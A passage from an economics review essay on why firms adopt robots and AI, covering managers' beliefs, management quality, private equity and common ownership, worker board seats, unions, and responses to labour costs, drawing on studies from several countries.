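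The other possible explanation is that the data are too old. In 2005, a Danish manager could buy a robot to weld or stack boxes, but not software to answer customers' emails. Most employees did work that no robot on sale could do, so most managers had no decision to make about robots. Today's AI tools apply to far more jobs and need less capital. Many may also save only a little money, and a manager's view should matter most when the savings are small. The American data run until 2018 but don't measure robots or software, so they can't be used to test this explanation.

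The wage reading explains more of what happened, because old technology can't explain why pay fell behind. But it describes what business managers did when robots were the main alternative, and the age of the data is a good reason not to extend it to AI. The two readings are compatible, since a manager who held down pay in 2005 because no machine could do the work might buy one that can in 2026. A researcher could test this by applying the same event study to AI purchases since 2023, as the chief executives' degrees are already on record.

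### Telling managers that AI replaces people

The effect of a manager's degree is hard to separate from the rest of their career, but researchers can randomly assign managers to receive information meant to change their beliefs about a technology. Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) did this in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, with about 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain in November 2025. Each manager watched one of three videos, about two minutes long. One summarised evidence that AI raises productivity, one summarised evidence that it displaces workers, and a neutral one described the main AI companies. The managers then rated how likely they were to adopt AI, argue for it at work, and hire or lay off staff.

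Managers who watched the video about displacement scored 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations lower on adopting and promoting AI than those who watched the neutral video. About two in three of them fell below the neutral group's average, compared with the one in two expected if the video had no effect. If most managers held the cost-cutting view, the video should have made them more willing to adopt AI, since they learned from it that AI could do the work of people they were paying.

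The productivity video had no significant effect on average. Over 70 per cent of the managers already felt positive about AI, and about three-quarters said their teams used it at least weekly, so they probably already believed most of what was in the video. The video did make managers keener to promote AI where their teams used it little or executives gave it less support.

This is the clearest evidence that beliefs can change managers' plans to adopt a technology, because each manager saw a randomly assigned video. It is weaker evidence about the two views of management, because the video changed managers' beliefs about AI, not about how a firm makes money, and Merritt and colleagues did not sort the managers into cost-cutters and value-creators beforehand. Their closest measure was hiring plans. Managers who had expected to take on more staff in the coming year pulled back from AI the most.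 Perhaps managers planning to grow see less use for a tool that replaces workers, but their firms may also have had more customers.

The displacement video lowered staffing intentions by 0.2 standard deviations, so concern for staff can't be the whole explanation either. A manager who rejected AI to protect her team should have kept her hiring plans or raised them. Merritt and colleagues found that changes in managers' beliefs about AI could not account for the drop. Some managers may have put off hiring because they thought their company would soon cut jobs anyway. Others may have worried about their own jobs, since a company can easily do without a supervisor who has no staff.

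The managers also only stated their intentions, minutes after the video, to researchers who were paying them. Nobody checked whether they bought less AI in the following months. Merritt and colleagues therefore go further than their evidence when they conclude that middle managers can be "decisive bottlenecks". The idea is still plausible, because they cite a study of football factories in Pakistan where workers misled the owners about a cost-saving technology and few factories adopted it, despite its clear benefits. An owner who never hears that a tool works will not buy it, whatever his view of management.

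If middle managers have this influence, the chief executive's degree is an incomplete measure of a firm's view. A chief executive who wants to replace call-centre agents with AI depends on supervisors to pick the tasks, test the software and report on the results. Reluctant supervisors could delay adoption even at a firm whose annual report is full of lean thinking. Researchers could then conclude from the data that the chief executive's view was unimportant, when it was strong but supervisors had obstructed it.

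### Good management as a rival explanation

Some firms adopt new technology early because their managers are competent, not because of how those managers think profit arises. *Americans Do IT Better* (2012), by Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen, found that American multinationals in Europe got more productivity from information technology than other multinationals there did. British workplaces got more productivity from their computers after American companies took them over, but not after other foreign firms did. The paper attributes most of the American advantage to stricter management of people, such as promoting good performers quickly and dealing with bad ones.

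*More than just plug and play* (Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examines whether firms' management practices predict their decision to adopt AI. It uses a British government survey in which firms reported their management practices in 2020, including how they set targets and measured performance, and the technologies they used in the 2023 round. Among 1,292 firms, those with higher management scores in 2020 were significantly more likely to use AI three years later. Higher scores also predicted which of the firms without AI planned to adopt it in 2024.

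Performance measurement was the strongest predictor of AI adoption. Practices for continuous improvement and for managing employees had weaker effects or no detectable ones. This makes sense in a call centre, where a manager who already records how long each call takes and how many customers ring back can find out within weeks whether an AI assistant helps. Among firms with several sites, those that left product development to the individual sites were also more likely to adopt AI, perhaps because people close to the work can see where it would be useful.

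The same management scores did not predict the use of robots, specialised equipment or specialised software. Coyle and colleagues take this as a sign that the link with AI is real, because firms that were simply better at everything should have had more robots too. The check is sensible but weak, because many firms in a survey of the whole economy have no use for robots, so a sample of this size could easily miss a connection, just as the Danish study could. Finding a clear link for AI and an unclear one for robots also does not prove that the two links differ.

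A management score doesn't measure whether managers take a cost-cutting or a value-creating view. Two call centres could both track every call and review their targets each month, one to find agents it can dismiss and the other to find customers it could serve better. Both would get high scores and would probably adopt AI early. If so, management quality would predict adoption, while the managers' views would be visible later, in how the firms used the tool and who gained from it.

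The equation for a fair test therefore needs another term:

Y = a + b·V + m·M + c·W + d·D + e·S + error

M is the quality of management, and the other letters mean what they did before. A researcher who leaves out M could mistake the effects of competence for the effects of a manager's view. Suppose that managers with business degrees measure performance more carefully, and that careful measurement makes AI easier to adopt. The researcher would then find that these managers adopt more AI, and might wrongly conclude that they did so to cut costs. As with wages, the researcher has to measure M before the manager takes over, because a cost-cutter may introduce strict targets and then buy AI to meet them.

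Firms score higher for close monitoring and the quick removal of weak performers, and a cost-cutter would probably approve of both. So part of the link between performance measurement and AI could reflect a cost-cutting view.

Acemoglu and colleagues found that productivity did not rise in either country when business managers arrived. It should have risen if business managers were just better managers, so the result suggests that the business degree and the management score measure different things. They allow that business managers may have made some improvements, but that the loss of skilled staff and goodwill cancelled these out. They suggest combining their method with detailed surveys of management practices, which would show what business managers change. With data on AI as well, a researcher could compare equally well-run firms whose managers do and don't have business degrees, and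 see whether they buy the same tools and whether their workers get the same raise afterwards.

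## Do owners who want cash paid out automate more?

Chief executives answer to owners, so researchers can also look for the two views of management among owners. An owner who wants cash soon seems likely to pick a cost-cutting chief executive, while one who will hold the shares for decades can wait for a new product to sell. Research on buybacks suggests that companies whose owners want cash buy fewer machines, since companies that started buying back shares trimmed their capital spending. Private equity firms are a harder case, because they want their money back within a few years but can also pay for new technology.

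### How a buyout works

A private equity firm buys control of a company with borrowed money and a fund raised from investors such as pension schemes. The company then has to service the debt. *Private Equity, Layoffs, and Job Polarization* (Olsson and Tåg, 2017) cites a sample of buyouts in which debt supplied 69 per cent of the money on average. In Sweden, the median fund sold its company after 4.5 years.

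Michael Jensen, who helped to develop the theory of agency costs, argued in 1989 that buyouts stop managers from wasting money. In his account, debt forces managers to find cash, shares in the company reward them for finding it, and a small board watches them. A study cited by Olsson and Tåg found that companies owned by private equity firms have 40 per cent fewer private jets than similar listed companies.

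A fund that plans to sell a company soon can still gain from labour-saving technology that pays off slowly. Suppose it buys a company for $80 million, eight times its $10 million yearly profit, and installs warehouse software that costs $3 million and saves $1 million a year in wages. Over five years the software saves $5 million, and if the next buyer also pays eight times yearly profit, the company sells for $8 million more than it would have without the software. The fund is therefore paid for savings that will arrive after it sells. It would probably get less for a training programme whose benefits had not yet shown up in profits, so a fund that plans to sell may favour labour-saving tools over slower ways of creating value.

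### Routine workers in Sweden

Olsson and Tåg studied 239 Swedish buyouts between 2002 and 2008, which involved 409 firms. Their sample was everyone who worked at those firms a year before the buyout was announced. They used government registers to follow these workers for four years, including those who left.

To separate the new owners' aims from the condition of the companies they chose, Olsson and Tåg matched each bought-out firm with one that had no buyout but was similar in size, age, growth, productivity and the share of staff in routine jobs. Unemployment had moved in parallel in the two groups before the buyouts. The main results were similar when the comparison firms had been taken over by other kinds of buyer, so a change of owner alone does not explain them.

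On average, the buyouts did not change a worker's chance of spending at least a day unemployed in a given year. But in firms whose value added per employee had been below the median for their industry, that chance nearly doubled for people in routine jobs, rising by 10.2 percentage points. It rose by 8.6 points for people whose jobs could be moved abroad. Neither group was measurably worse off in the more productive firms.

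One would expect this if the new owners automated some jobs and offshored others, but Olsson and Tåg had no data on machines. Their closest measure was intangible assets, which include software. In the lagging firms, these grew by 4.8 million kronor within four years, almost a sixteenfold increase, but the firms had started with only about 300,000 kronor. Value added per employee rose by 88 per cent, but this figure is hard to trust because more of the bought firms than of the comparison firms dropped out of the data.

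Olsson and Tåg think that the previous managers had avoided automation because it was unpleasant. If so, the layoffs may have had more to do with how closely the new owners supervised managers than with how soon they wanted cash. A family that planned to keep the firm for 50 years but supervised its managers as closely might have bought the same software. Matching also can't rule out that private equity firms picked companies already in trouble, and Olsson and Tåg do not claim to have proved causation.

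Most of the people who became unemployed found another job within a year. But among routine workers in the lagging firms, yearly labour income fell by about 13 per cent compared with similar workers elsewhere.

### Workers who gained from new technology

Agrawal and Tambe (2016), in *Private equity and workers' career paths*, found a group of workers in the United States who fared better. They used a 10 per cent sample of about 23 million CVs from a job-search website, and compared each person who had worked at a company during its buyout with four people of similar education and occupation who had joined similar companies in the same year.

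After a buyout, companies hired about 3 to 7 per cent more information-technology (IT) staff. Their employees later spent 6 to 8 percentage points more of their careers employed than matched workers did, counting time at the original company. The gain was about 17 points where IT hiring had risen most, and was not statistically significant elsewhere. It was measurable only for people whose jobs involved analysing data, solving problems or using computers.

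Agrawal and Tambe conclude that these employees learned skills that other employers wanted. People who left within about 1.3 years of the buyout had no measurable gain, which fits this explanation because skills take time to learn. It also fits the possibility that the new managers kept the ablest people. Agrawal and Tambe reply that such selection should have produced gains in every kind of job. That is reasonable, although managers may have been most selective when filling the jobs that mattered most to the new systems.

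They also checked whether private equity firms had bought companies that already had better staff. People who had left the same companies before the buyout took slightly longer than their matches to find new work, so the companies' staff had not been unusually employable all along. However, the sample would miss a machine operator who lost his job and never put a CV online, the sort of person who did badly in Sweden.

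The Swedish and American results support both extraction and upgrading. A clerk could lose his job to new ordering software while a planner learns skills from using it that raise her pay, and the owner would gain from both. Some of the disagreement about private equity comes from treating extraction and upgrading as competing descriptions of what happens to the same workers.

### Listed companies shrink and private ones grow

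The effects of buyouts on jobs vary from one setting to another, which suggests that the wish for cash doesn't determine what happens to jobs. In *The (Heterogeneous) Economic Effects of Private Equity Buyouts*, Davis, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2025) matched about 6,000 American buyouts to census records and used 3,600 of them for their main estimates. They compared each bought-out company with others in the same industry, of similar size and age, that never had a buyout.

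| Company bought | Employment | Employment, leaving out sites bought or sold | Revenue per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Listed on the stock market** | −11.9% | −10.6% | +28.4%* |
| **Privately held** | +14.9% | +4.7% | +10.8% |
| **Division of a larger company** | −0.2%* | −5.3%* | −6.3%* |
| **Owned by another private equity firm** | +10.6% | +6.6% | +1.9%* |

These are changes over two years, relative to the comparison companies. An asterisk marks a figure that is not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

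Davis and colleagues suggest that listed companies with many small shareholders often have costs to cut, while private companies may lack the money to expand. The same fund could therefore act like a cost-cutter in one company and a value-creator in another. The growth of private companies also overstates how many jobs they created, because two-thirds of it came from buying and selling sites, and the people at an acquired site already had jobs.

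Revenue per worker rose by an estimated 7.6 per cent across all buyouts, though with a wide margin of error. More than four-fifths of the rise came from faster revenue growth and the rest from having fewer workers. This counts against the idea that private equity owners mainly extract value. But Davis and colleagues did not measure robots or software, so they can't show how much of the growth came from technology.

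Marginal Revolution's *The economic effects of private equity buyouts* (2019) quotes a 2019 draft of the study, in which average earnings per worker fell by 1.7 per cent after a buyout. This removed most of the premium that these employees had earned over workers at the comparison companies. Business managers also held down pay without any detectable change in the number of robots, so some private equity owners may be capturing the same kind of rent whether or not they automate.

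Davis and colleagues also found that some private equity firms consistently added more jobs than others, from one fund to the next. This may be the study's most useful result for forecasting what a new owner will do. A union could look up a buyer's earlier deals before the sale goes through, which avoids the circularity problem. Part of the difference could still come from specialisation, since a firm that always buys struggling retailers will cut jobs more often than one that buys growing software companies.

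Owners may also pass on their approach through the people they appoint. In *Private Equity Ownership and Human Capital Acquisition Strategy*, Pak used the career histories of nearly 11 million employees and found that companies owned by private equity tend to recruit managers from other such companies, often ones with the same owner. Researchers who study managers but ignore ownership could therefore credit a chief executive with a policy the fund chose.

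### Newer deals and AI

The older results may not describe today's buyouts. Mittal (2023), in *Desperate Capital Breeds Productivity Loss*, found that American buyouts raised labour productivity until 2011 and lowered it substantially afterwards. The decline was concentrated in companies funded mainly by the most underfunded public pension schemes. Funds with too much money to spend may be buying companies they cannot improve.

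Private equity firms are now trying to introduce AI across many of their companies at once. The Private Equity Stakeholder Project, which campaigns against the industry's practices, has described agreements in 2026 to bring OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools to these companies, and talks with Google about a similar one. It also points to a media-measurement company that had about 15,000 employees before Elliott and Brookfield took it private and has about 13,000 now. The group attributes the difference to the owners, but without comparable companies one can't tell how many jobs would have gone anyway, or whether AI played a part.

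There is little sign so far that companies owned by private equity firms are ahead in adopting AI. Accordion's *AI is changing finance. Private equity is behind* (2026) puts AI adoption at 59 per cent among companies with private equity owners and 77 per cent among those with venture capital. Accordion sells services to private equity firms, so it has an interest in telling them they are behind. Venture capitalists mostly back young technology companies, so it would be more informative to compare private equity-owned companies with ordinary firms of the same age and industry.

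### Pressure from the stock market

Shareholders of listed companies can press for quick returns without buying the whole company. Researchers disagree about how this affects innovation. Several studies found less innovation where institutions held their shares for shorter periods, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Transient Institutional Investors Really Impede Innovation?* (2023). But Giannetti and Yu, in *Adapting to Radical Change*, found that after a shock to their industry, firms with more short-term investors introduced new products and invested more than similar firms. Impatient shareholders may be harmful in ordinary times but useful when a company has to change. Neither result is specifically about labour-saving technology.

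Activist hedge funds, which buy a minority stake in a company and demand changes, have a better record on productivity than their critics expect. In *The Real Effects of Hedge Fund Activism*, Brav, Jiang and Kim found that the average target became more productive after the fund invested (reported in World Economic Forum, 2015). They also found that employees worked fewer hours and that their wages stagnated, so workers apparently got little of the gain.

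The most direct recent evidence on automation concerns a different feature of ownership. Emmens, Hutschenreiter and colleagues (2026), in *From Shares to Machines*, asked what happens when the same investors own several companies that hire in the same area. A company that takes on more workers pushes up local wages, which costs its neighbours money. If it gives some weight to the profits of a neighbour with the same owners, a new worker seems to cost:

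Wage + (rise in local wage × own workers) + weight × (rise in local wage × neighbour's workers)

Suppose the wage is $40,000, two neighbouring companies have 500 workers each, and one more hire at either company raises everyone's yearly pay by $20 at both. The hire then costs the company $50,000, because it also has to pay its existing workers $10,000 more. The neighbour's wage bill rises by $10,000 too, so if the company gives the neighbour's profits a weight of 0.3, it counts the cost of the hire as $53,000. A machine that does the work for $52,000 is now worth buying, although neither the wage nor the machine's price has changed.

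To test this, Emmens and colleagues used 53 mergers between investment institutions from 1990 to 2010. If one institution owned part of a company and the other owned part of its neighbour, the merger gave the two companies a common owner. Institutions are unlikely to merge because of how one company in their portfolio plans to automate, so studying mergers separates the effect of ownership from owners' choice of which companies to invest in better than the buyout studies do.

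When common ownership with local rivals rose, a company became about 22 percentage points more likely to patent an automation technology in a given year, an increase of roughly half, and its employment grew more slowly. Common ownership with companies that hired elsewhere had no significant effect on automation patenting or employment growth. This difference is good evidence that competition for workers matters.

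But a company may never install an invention it has patented. The software that sorted the patents misclassified more than a fifth of those used to check it, and its automation category includes a taco machine and a hair-dye applicator. Emmens and colleagues got similar results when they looked at automation patents that covered production processes, which gives the finding some support. They did not observe how an investor with a small stake persuades managers to take a neighbouring company's wage bill into account. Herkenhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Private Equity and Workers*, looked for a related pattern in American buyouts and found no evidence that the new owners set pay and employment according to their power over local labour markets.

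Even if the explanation is right, it doesn't require managers to hold a cost-cutting view. A chief executive who cares only about new products would face the same financial calculation once her shareholders also owned a neighbouring factory. Ownership can therefore predict automation even when managers' beliefs don't.

### When workers have seats on the board

Economists have a reason to expect firms that answer to their workers to adopt less labour-saving technology, which they call the hold-up problem. Suppose a machine costs $100,000 and will earn $120,000. If workers can demand a quarter of the earnings once the machine is in place, the owner keeps $90,000 and would lose $10,000 by buying it. On this theory, giving workers more power reduces investment, even in machines that put nobody's job at risk.

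A German reform in August 1994 made it possible to test this. German stock corporations have a supervisory board that appoints and oversees the managers, and the law had reserved a third of its seats for workers' representatives. The reform abolished this requirement for newly incorporated companies but kept it for existing ones. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) compares companies incorporated shortly before the reform with those incorporated shortly after. The date of incorporation decided which rule applied, so the comparison does not depend on whether worker-friendly owners had chosen to give workers seats. The paper also checks the results against limited liability companies, whose rules had not changed.

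Companies with workers on the board did not invest less. According to a summary of the study by Jäger and colleagues, these companies had long-term capital stocks 40 to 50 per cent larger, but the published paper is more cautious, stating that board seats raised investment "if anything". In a 2019 draft, Jäger and colleagues also reported more capital per worker, less outsourcing and a moderate shift towards skilled staff. Wages and the labour share did not change.

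The capital could include buildings as well as robots, so this does not prove that workers' representatives welcome automation. A third of the seats is also too few to outvote the shareholders, so the German result is better evidence about giving workers information and a hearing than about giving them control. It still counts heavily against the hold-up prediction. Investment seems to have risen both under private equity owners in Sweden and under German boards with workers on them, but the Swedish workers whose jobs could move abroad lost out, while the German companies outsourced less. The amount a firm invested therefore does not show whose interests its owners were serving.

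In *Robots and Worker Voice* (2020), Belloc, Burdin and Landini used a survey of more than 20,000 workplaces in 28 European countries and found that those with a works council or similar body were more likely to use robots and AI tools for analysing data. They adjusted for other differences between workplaces, but the result is still a correlation. A successful factory may be able to afford robots and also have the stable workforce that elects a council. Employees may also organise because they expect robots to be introduced.

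Workers who own shares have a further reason to accept machines, because they receive part of the profit. *Corporate governance, ownership, and the introduction of new technology* compares American factories whose employees own stock through a company plan with conventional factories of similar size in the same industry and area. The employee-owned factories were more likely to adopt robots and AI, and adoption was more likely where the plan held more assets per employee. But profitable companies have more valuable shares and more money for robots, so the link between plan assets and adoption could appear even if ownership didn't affect anyone's attitude.

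None of this evidence supports the prediction that firms answerable to workers adopt less labour-saving technology. A plausible reason is that employees resist it less when they can bargain over what happens to them afterwards, as they could at Deutsche Telekom.

### Unions can push both ways

A union that raises wages without having a say over technology may speed up automation, as the welder's high pay did in the earlier example. Public conflict might have a similar effect. *Forced to Change?*, a study of listed American companies, links media coverage of a firm's labour problems to investment in AI, which managers may see as a way to avoid such problems.

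Olsson and Tåg considered whether private equity owners cut Swedish jobs by breaking unions rather than by automating. If so, unemployment should have risen most among blue-collar workers in construction and transport, where unions were most willing to strike. They found a small rise of 1.3 percentage points in firms that had little debt before the buyout, but it was only weakly significant and not statistically different from the change among other blue-collar workers. They had to infer union membership from a worker's industry, so they could have missed a real effect.

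Some unions are strong enough to block labour-saving machines. Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days in October 2024. Their new contract raises wages by about 62 per cent over six years and keeps a ban on fully automated terminals. The higher wages give port operators there a stronger reason to automate, but the contract leaves them little freedom to do it, whether their owners want cash next year or in 20 years.

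## Do firms buy robots and other machines to cut labour costs?

When researchers ask firms why they bought a robot or another new machine, better quality usually comes ahead of lower labour costs. But firms also buy more machines where workers become scarce or expensive, which suggests that labour costs do matter to them. If firms misreport or simplify their motives, a stated motive is a poor measure of a manager's view.

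### Robots and priorities in Canada

Canada makes hardly any industrial robots, so customs records show which Canadian firms buy them. In *The Employment Consequences of Robots*, Dixon (2020) linked these records to a government survey. Workplaces in the survey rated how important various aims were to their business strategy in 2001, 2003 and 2005, including reducing labour costs and improving the quality of products and services. Dixon tested whether a workplace's ratings changed as its stock of robots grew, and later published a version of the study with Bryan Hong and Lynn Wu.

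Quality became more important as workplaces acquired robots. The coefficient was 0.108 (standard error 0.013; 8,906 observations), which means that doubling the value of a workplace's existing robots went with a rise of about 0.07 points on a five-point scale. The coefficient for labour costs was 0.027 (standard error 0.036), so it could be zero or nearly as large as the one for quality. A more informative comparison, of closely matched workplaces (889 observations), gave a coefficient of −0.001 for labour costs (standard error 0.020) and still gave 0.103 for quality.

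Dixon's conclusion that firms do not adopt robots to reduce labour costs goes further than the evidence. These regressions estimate how the rating varies with the stock of robots, so they show an association and don't test whether priorities predict purchases. A firm might buy a robot to save wages, find that its welds are more even, and only then make quality part of its strategy. The survey also asked about business strategy in general, not about the robots.

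Another weakness of the method is that it uses only changes within a workplace. Suppose a factory rates labour costs "crucial" in all three surveys and buys more robots each time. It is the kind of committed cost-cutter researchers would want to find, but because its rating never changes, it pulls the estimated link between robots and labour costs towards zero.

Employment grew at the firms that bought robots. On an index where 100 is a firm's first year in the data, it stood at 106 in the year before the first purchase, 117 in the year of the purchase and 121 five years later. But workplaces with robots had about half as many managers in 2003 as in 2001, while the number at other workplaces was the same in both years. As firms acquired robots, they also employed fewer middle-skilled workers, such as machinists and technicians, but more low-skilled and high-skilled workers.

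Dixon's explanation is that supervisors spend much of their time checking other people's work, and robots make fewer mistakes. If so, better quality also lets the firm save on supervisors' pay. A manager who says the aim is quality could be telling the truth and still expect to spend less on supervisors.

Dixon also found that as workplaces acquired robots, owners or corporate headquarters tended to take over the choice of production technology from managers. A researcher who asks plant managers for their views on labour costs may therefore be asking people who no longer choose the machines.

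### Grants for machines in Finland

A growing firm is likely to buy robots and hire people at the same time, so the Canadian figures can't show that robots created the jobs. A Finnish grant programme gives better evidence of cause. *New Evidence on the Effect of Technology on Employment and Skill Demand* (Hirvonen, Stenhammar and Tuhkuri, 2022) studies manufacturers that applied for these grants between 1994 and 2018. The European Union and the Finnish government share the cost, and firms can choose any new technology. Most applicants were small firms that made things like metal parts and machinery to order, and they typically wanted computer-controlled machine tools, often with a robot.

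Officials rejected about 15 per cent of applications, sometimes because the local budget had run out or the firm had missed a deadline. Hirvonen and colleagues used software to estimate each firm's chance of approval from the official's written evaluation, so that they could compare winners with equally promising losers. *Winners and Losers of Technology Grants* (Hirvonen, Stenhammar and Tuhkuri, 2025), a later version of the study, describes two applications that the software gave the same 94 per cent chance. One firm got money for equipment that included a laser cutter. Officials rejected the other firm's application for an engraving machine because the machine was second-hand and they thought it too minor. Employment at the winners and losers had also followed similar trends before they applied.

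Firms that won a grant invested about €130,000 more in machinery than firms that applied but did not get one. Over the five years after the application, the grant raised employment by 23 per cent (margin of error about 9 to 38 per cent), or about four extra jobs at a firm with 18 employees, the sample average. Revenue rose by about 30 per cent. The average education of the staff and the share of production workers stayed the same, so the new jobs were not mainly for engineers. Hirvonen and colleagues found similar effects when they compared grant winners with firms that had never applied, and when they studied large purchases of machinery made without a grant.

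### Process use and product use

Hirvonen and colleagues attribute the extra jobs to how the firms used their machines. Buying a welding robot to take over a welder's tasks and make the same product more cheaply is process use, while buying one to weld longer seams than a person can is product use.

They set this out in a model. To make q units, a firm needs:

Inputs = f + q / φ

Here f is a fixed amount that the firm needs however much it makes, and φ is its productivity. In process use, the firm accepts an additional fixed cost F, and the technology multiplies its productivity by ι, which is greater than 1:

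Inputs = f + F + q / (ι × φ)

The saving grows with the number of units a firm makes but the fixed cost does not, so using a robot to cut labour costs suits firms that make a lot of the same thing. Suppose a robot costs €100,000 over its life and saves €2 of labour on each piston. A factory that makes 500,000 pistons in that time saves €1 million. A small firm that makes 5,000 saves only €10,000 and would lose money on the robot, unless it can use it to make a better piston. If the better piston earns €25 more than the old one, 5,000 of them bring in an extra €125,000, and the robot is worth buying.

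In product use, the firm pays a fixed cost to enter the market for a new product and learns only afterwards how efficiently it can make that product. Other firms can enter too, so on average the new product is no more profitable than the old ones. The model therefore predicts different results for the two uses, and these predictions can be compared with what happened to the Finnish winners.

| | Process use | Product use | Finnish grant winners |
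|---|---|---|---|
| **Revenue** | Rises | Rises | Rose by about 30% |
| **Revenue per worker** | Rises | Stays the same | No detectable change |
| **Profit margin** | Rises | Stays the same | No detectable change |
| **Range of products** | Stays the same | Changes | Firms introduced and dropped more products |
| **Prices** | Fall if costs fall | Rise if quality improves | Rose by 31% among 217 firms with data |

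The pattern fits well with firms using machines to make new or better products. One of the firms makes pistons for industrial engines and had bought a robot arm and a machine tool. "With the old technologies, we couldn't make these pistons," its chief executive told the researchers. The arm automated some tasks, but the firm grew and hired people because it could sell larger and more efficient pistons.

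However, revenue per worker did not rise at these firms, so the machines may not have saved labour at all. If the firms also charged higher prices, each worker may have produced fewer units than before, though perhaps better ones. The Finnish study is therefore good evidence that manufacturers can use robots and machine tools to expand, but weaker evidence about what they do with a machine that would let them make the same parts with fewer people.

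### Would an applicant admit to replacing workers?

Hirvonen and colleagues also classified each project's purpose from programme officials' summaries. They counted a project as product use if its summary mentioned new products, new markets, changing demand, growth or something similar, and 91 per cent of projects met this test.

This definition of product use is generous. It covers a firm that wanted to make its old crankcase more cheaply and sell more of it, if the summary mentioned growth, and a firm that planned both a new product and a smaller workforce. The later version counts the aims separately: 74 per cent of firms cited expansion, 31 per cent new products and 30 per cent better quality. Only 14 per cent gave reasons to do with their workforce. But *What Do Technology Grants Do?* (Hirvonen, Stenhammar and Tuhkuri, 2025) reports that 52 per cent mentioned productivity, an aim that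 both managers of the call centre would have given.

Applicants also had a reason not to mention plans to cut jobs, since one purpose of the programme is to stimulate employment. The researchers give some good reasons to trust the applications anyway. Firms received money only for the equipment they had described, and the government audited about 30 per cent of them. The researchers also read every rejected application and found none that officials had turned down mainly because of its effect on jobs. But auditors could check only whether a robot had arrived, not why the firm wanted it. And applicants hadn't read the rejected applications, so they could only guess what officials would hold against them.

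Some of the same firms also answered a separate innovation survey, which had no bearing on who got a grant. In it, 21 per cent rated lower labour costs as a highly important aim, compared with 27 per cent for better quality and 43 per cent for solutions tailored to particular customers. Labour costs were still not the leading motive, but they were much closer to quality than in the grant applications. The 2022 paper used this survey to classify 97 per cent of projects as product use, but a firm that rated both quality and labour costs as important fits neither of the paper's two categories, and there were probably many such firms.

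The strongest argument for the researchers' interpretation rests on what the winners did, so it doesn't depend on anyone's honesty. They employed 23 per cent more workers, which firms secretly planning to replace workers would not normally have done. Such firms would also have had little reason to spend more on marketing, as the winners did.

The most useful result for predicting what firms will do concerns the 9 per cent of projects without a product aim. There was some evidence that employment grew less at these firms, and the average education of their staff rose by 0.14 years, although this was only weakly significant. The later version also reports that the few firms which particularly wanted to automate came to need more skilled workers. These firms wrote down their aims before they bought the machines, so their aims can be tested as predictions. The group is too small to settle much,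 but the results suggest that stated aims give some indication of what will happen to workers.

The researchers warn that their findings may not apply to cement, steel or high-volume assembly, where low costs are critical, and they don't extend them to software. Some of the Finnish managers' accounts suggest that markets influenced what firms used the technology for at least as much as anyone's view of management did. One manufacturer could have automated its assembly work, but that would have committed it to one model and one set of parts, and its customers expected frequent updates. Another said it could not compete with low-cost rivals and had to offer something unique. A manager focused on cutting costs might well have made the same decision at either firm.

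### What other firms say

In its 2019 Annual Business Survey, which covered more than 300,000 firms in all sectors, the US Census Bureau asked firms that used robots, AI or other advanced technologies why they had adopted them. Firms could give several reasons. *Automation and the Workforce* (Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reports that the most common was to improve the quality or reliability of their processes, but many firms, especially those with robots, also said they wanted to automate tasks that workers had been doing.

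American firms were thus fairly willing to admit to automation when no grant depended on the answer. Most did not report that these technologies had reduced their workforce, but firms that used them had higher output per worker and paid workers a smaller share of that output. This is consistent with the technologies replacing some labour, although firms with low labour shares may simply be more likely to adopt them.

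In China, firms may also buy robots because the government subsidises them. Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *The Rise of Robots in China*, used the China Employer-Employee Survey, a representative survey of manufacturers, to identify which factories had robots. They considered both rising wages and a national policy that promoted robots, partly through subsidies, as explanations for the growth in robot use. If a city pays for part of a robot, a factory may buy one even when neither the savings on wages nor the value to customers would have justified the full price.

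### When workers become scarce or expensive

Studies of labour supply don't depend on what managers will admit to, because researchers can observe how many workers are available and how many machines firms then buy. Ethan Lewis's *Immigration, Skill Mix, and Capital Skill Complementarity* (2011) compares American manufacturing plants in cities that received many low-skilled immigrants in the 1980s and 1990s with plants in cities that received far fewer. The plants in high-immigration cities installed less automation machinery per unit of output, even though both groups had similar plans for adopting it at first.

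Farmers faced the opposite change at the end of 1964, when the government ended an agreement with Mexico that had allowed nearly half a million seasonal workers, known as braceros, to work on American farms. In *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (2018), Michael Clemens, Ethan Lewis and Hannah Postel found that growers who could buy a suitable machine, such as a tomato harvester, soon did so. Where no such machine existed, growers tended to produce less of the crop. Farm wages did not rise faster in the states that had lost the most braceros, perhaps because farmers had mechanised instead of bidding for workers. Wage data alone would therefore not show why farmers bought the machines.

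Acemoglu and Restrepo found a similar pattern across countries in *Demographics and Automation* (2022). Robot adoption was higher in countries that were ageing faster and so running short of the middle-aged workers who do most manual production work. Ageing alone accounted for about 35 per cent of the variation in robot adoption between countries. Managers in Germany and South Korea may also think differently from managers elsewhere, but their views are unlikely to follow the age of the population so closely by coincidence.

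Governments also raise labour costs directly when they increase the minimum wage. Haichao Fan, Yichuan Hu and Lixin Tang (2021), in *Labor Costs and the Adoption of Robots in China*, found that Chinese manufacturers became more likely to import robots when their local minimum wage went up. In the United States, Grace Lordan and David Neumark (2018) showed in *People Versus Machines* that minimum-wage increases reduced the share of automatable jobs among low-skilled workers. The American evidence is less direct because it covers jobs rather than machines, and some employers may have cut those jobs without automating anything.

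*Robot adoption* (Mai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which also used Chinese customs records, concluded, however, that adoption depended more on the benefits firms expected from robots, and on pressure from other firms in their industry, than on rising employment costs. It notes that firms with robots do not appear to cut their workers' wages. But a firm can save on labour by employing fewer people at the same wage, and this saving may be one of the benefits it expects from a robot. Pressure from other firms is also hard to separate from wages, because rising pay across an industry can lead some factories to buy robots, which then puts pressure on the rest to follow.

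These studies cover different places and periods, and most suggest that firms automate more when labour is scarcer or more expensive. But each measures the average response, so none shows that managers' views are irrelevant. When the minimum wage rises in a Chinese city, most factories don't import a robot. Managers' beliefs could explain some of the difference between those that do and those that don't.

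### Dutch workers after automation

A firm may grow after it automates without keeping its existing workers. James Bessen, Maarten Goos and colleagues (2023) tracked these workers in *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?*, using Dutch records from 2000 to 2016. Dutch firms report what they spend on automation services from outside suppliers, and this spending tends to come in bursts. The study compared employees whose firm had such a burst with similar employees whose firm had one some years later. Since both groups' firms automated at some point, the comparison mostly avoids the differences between firms that automate and firms that never do.

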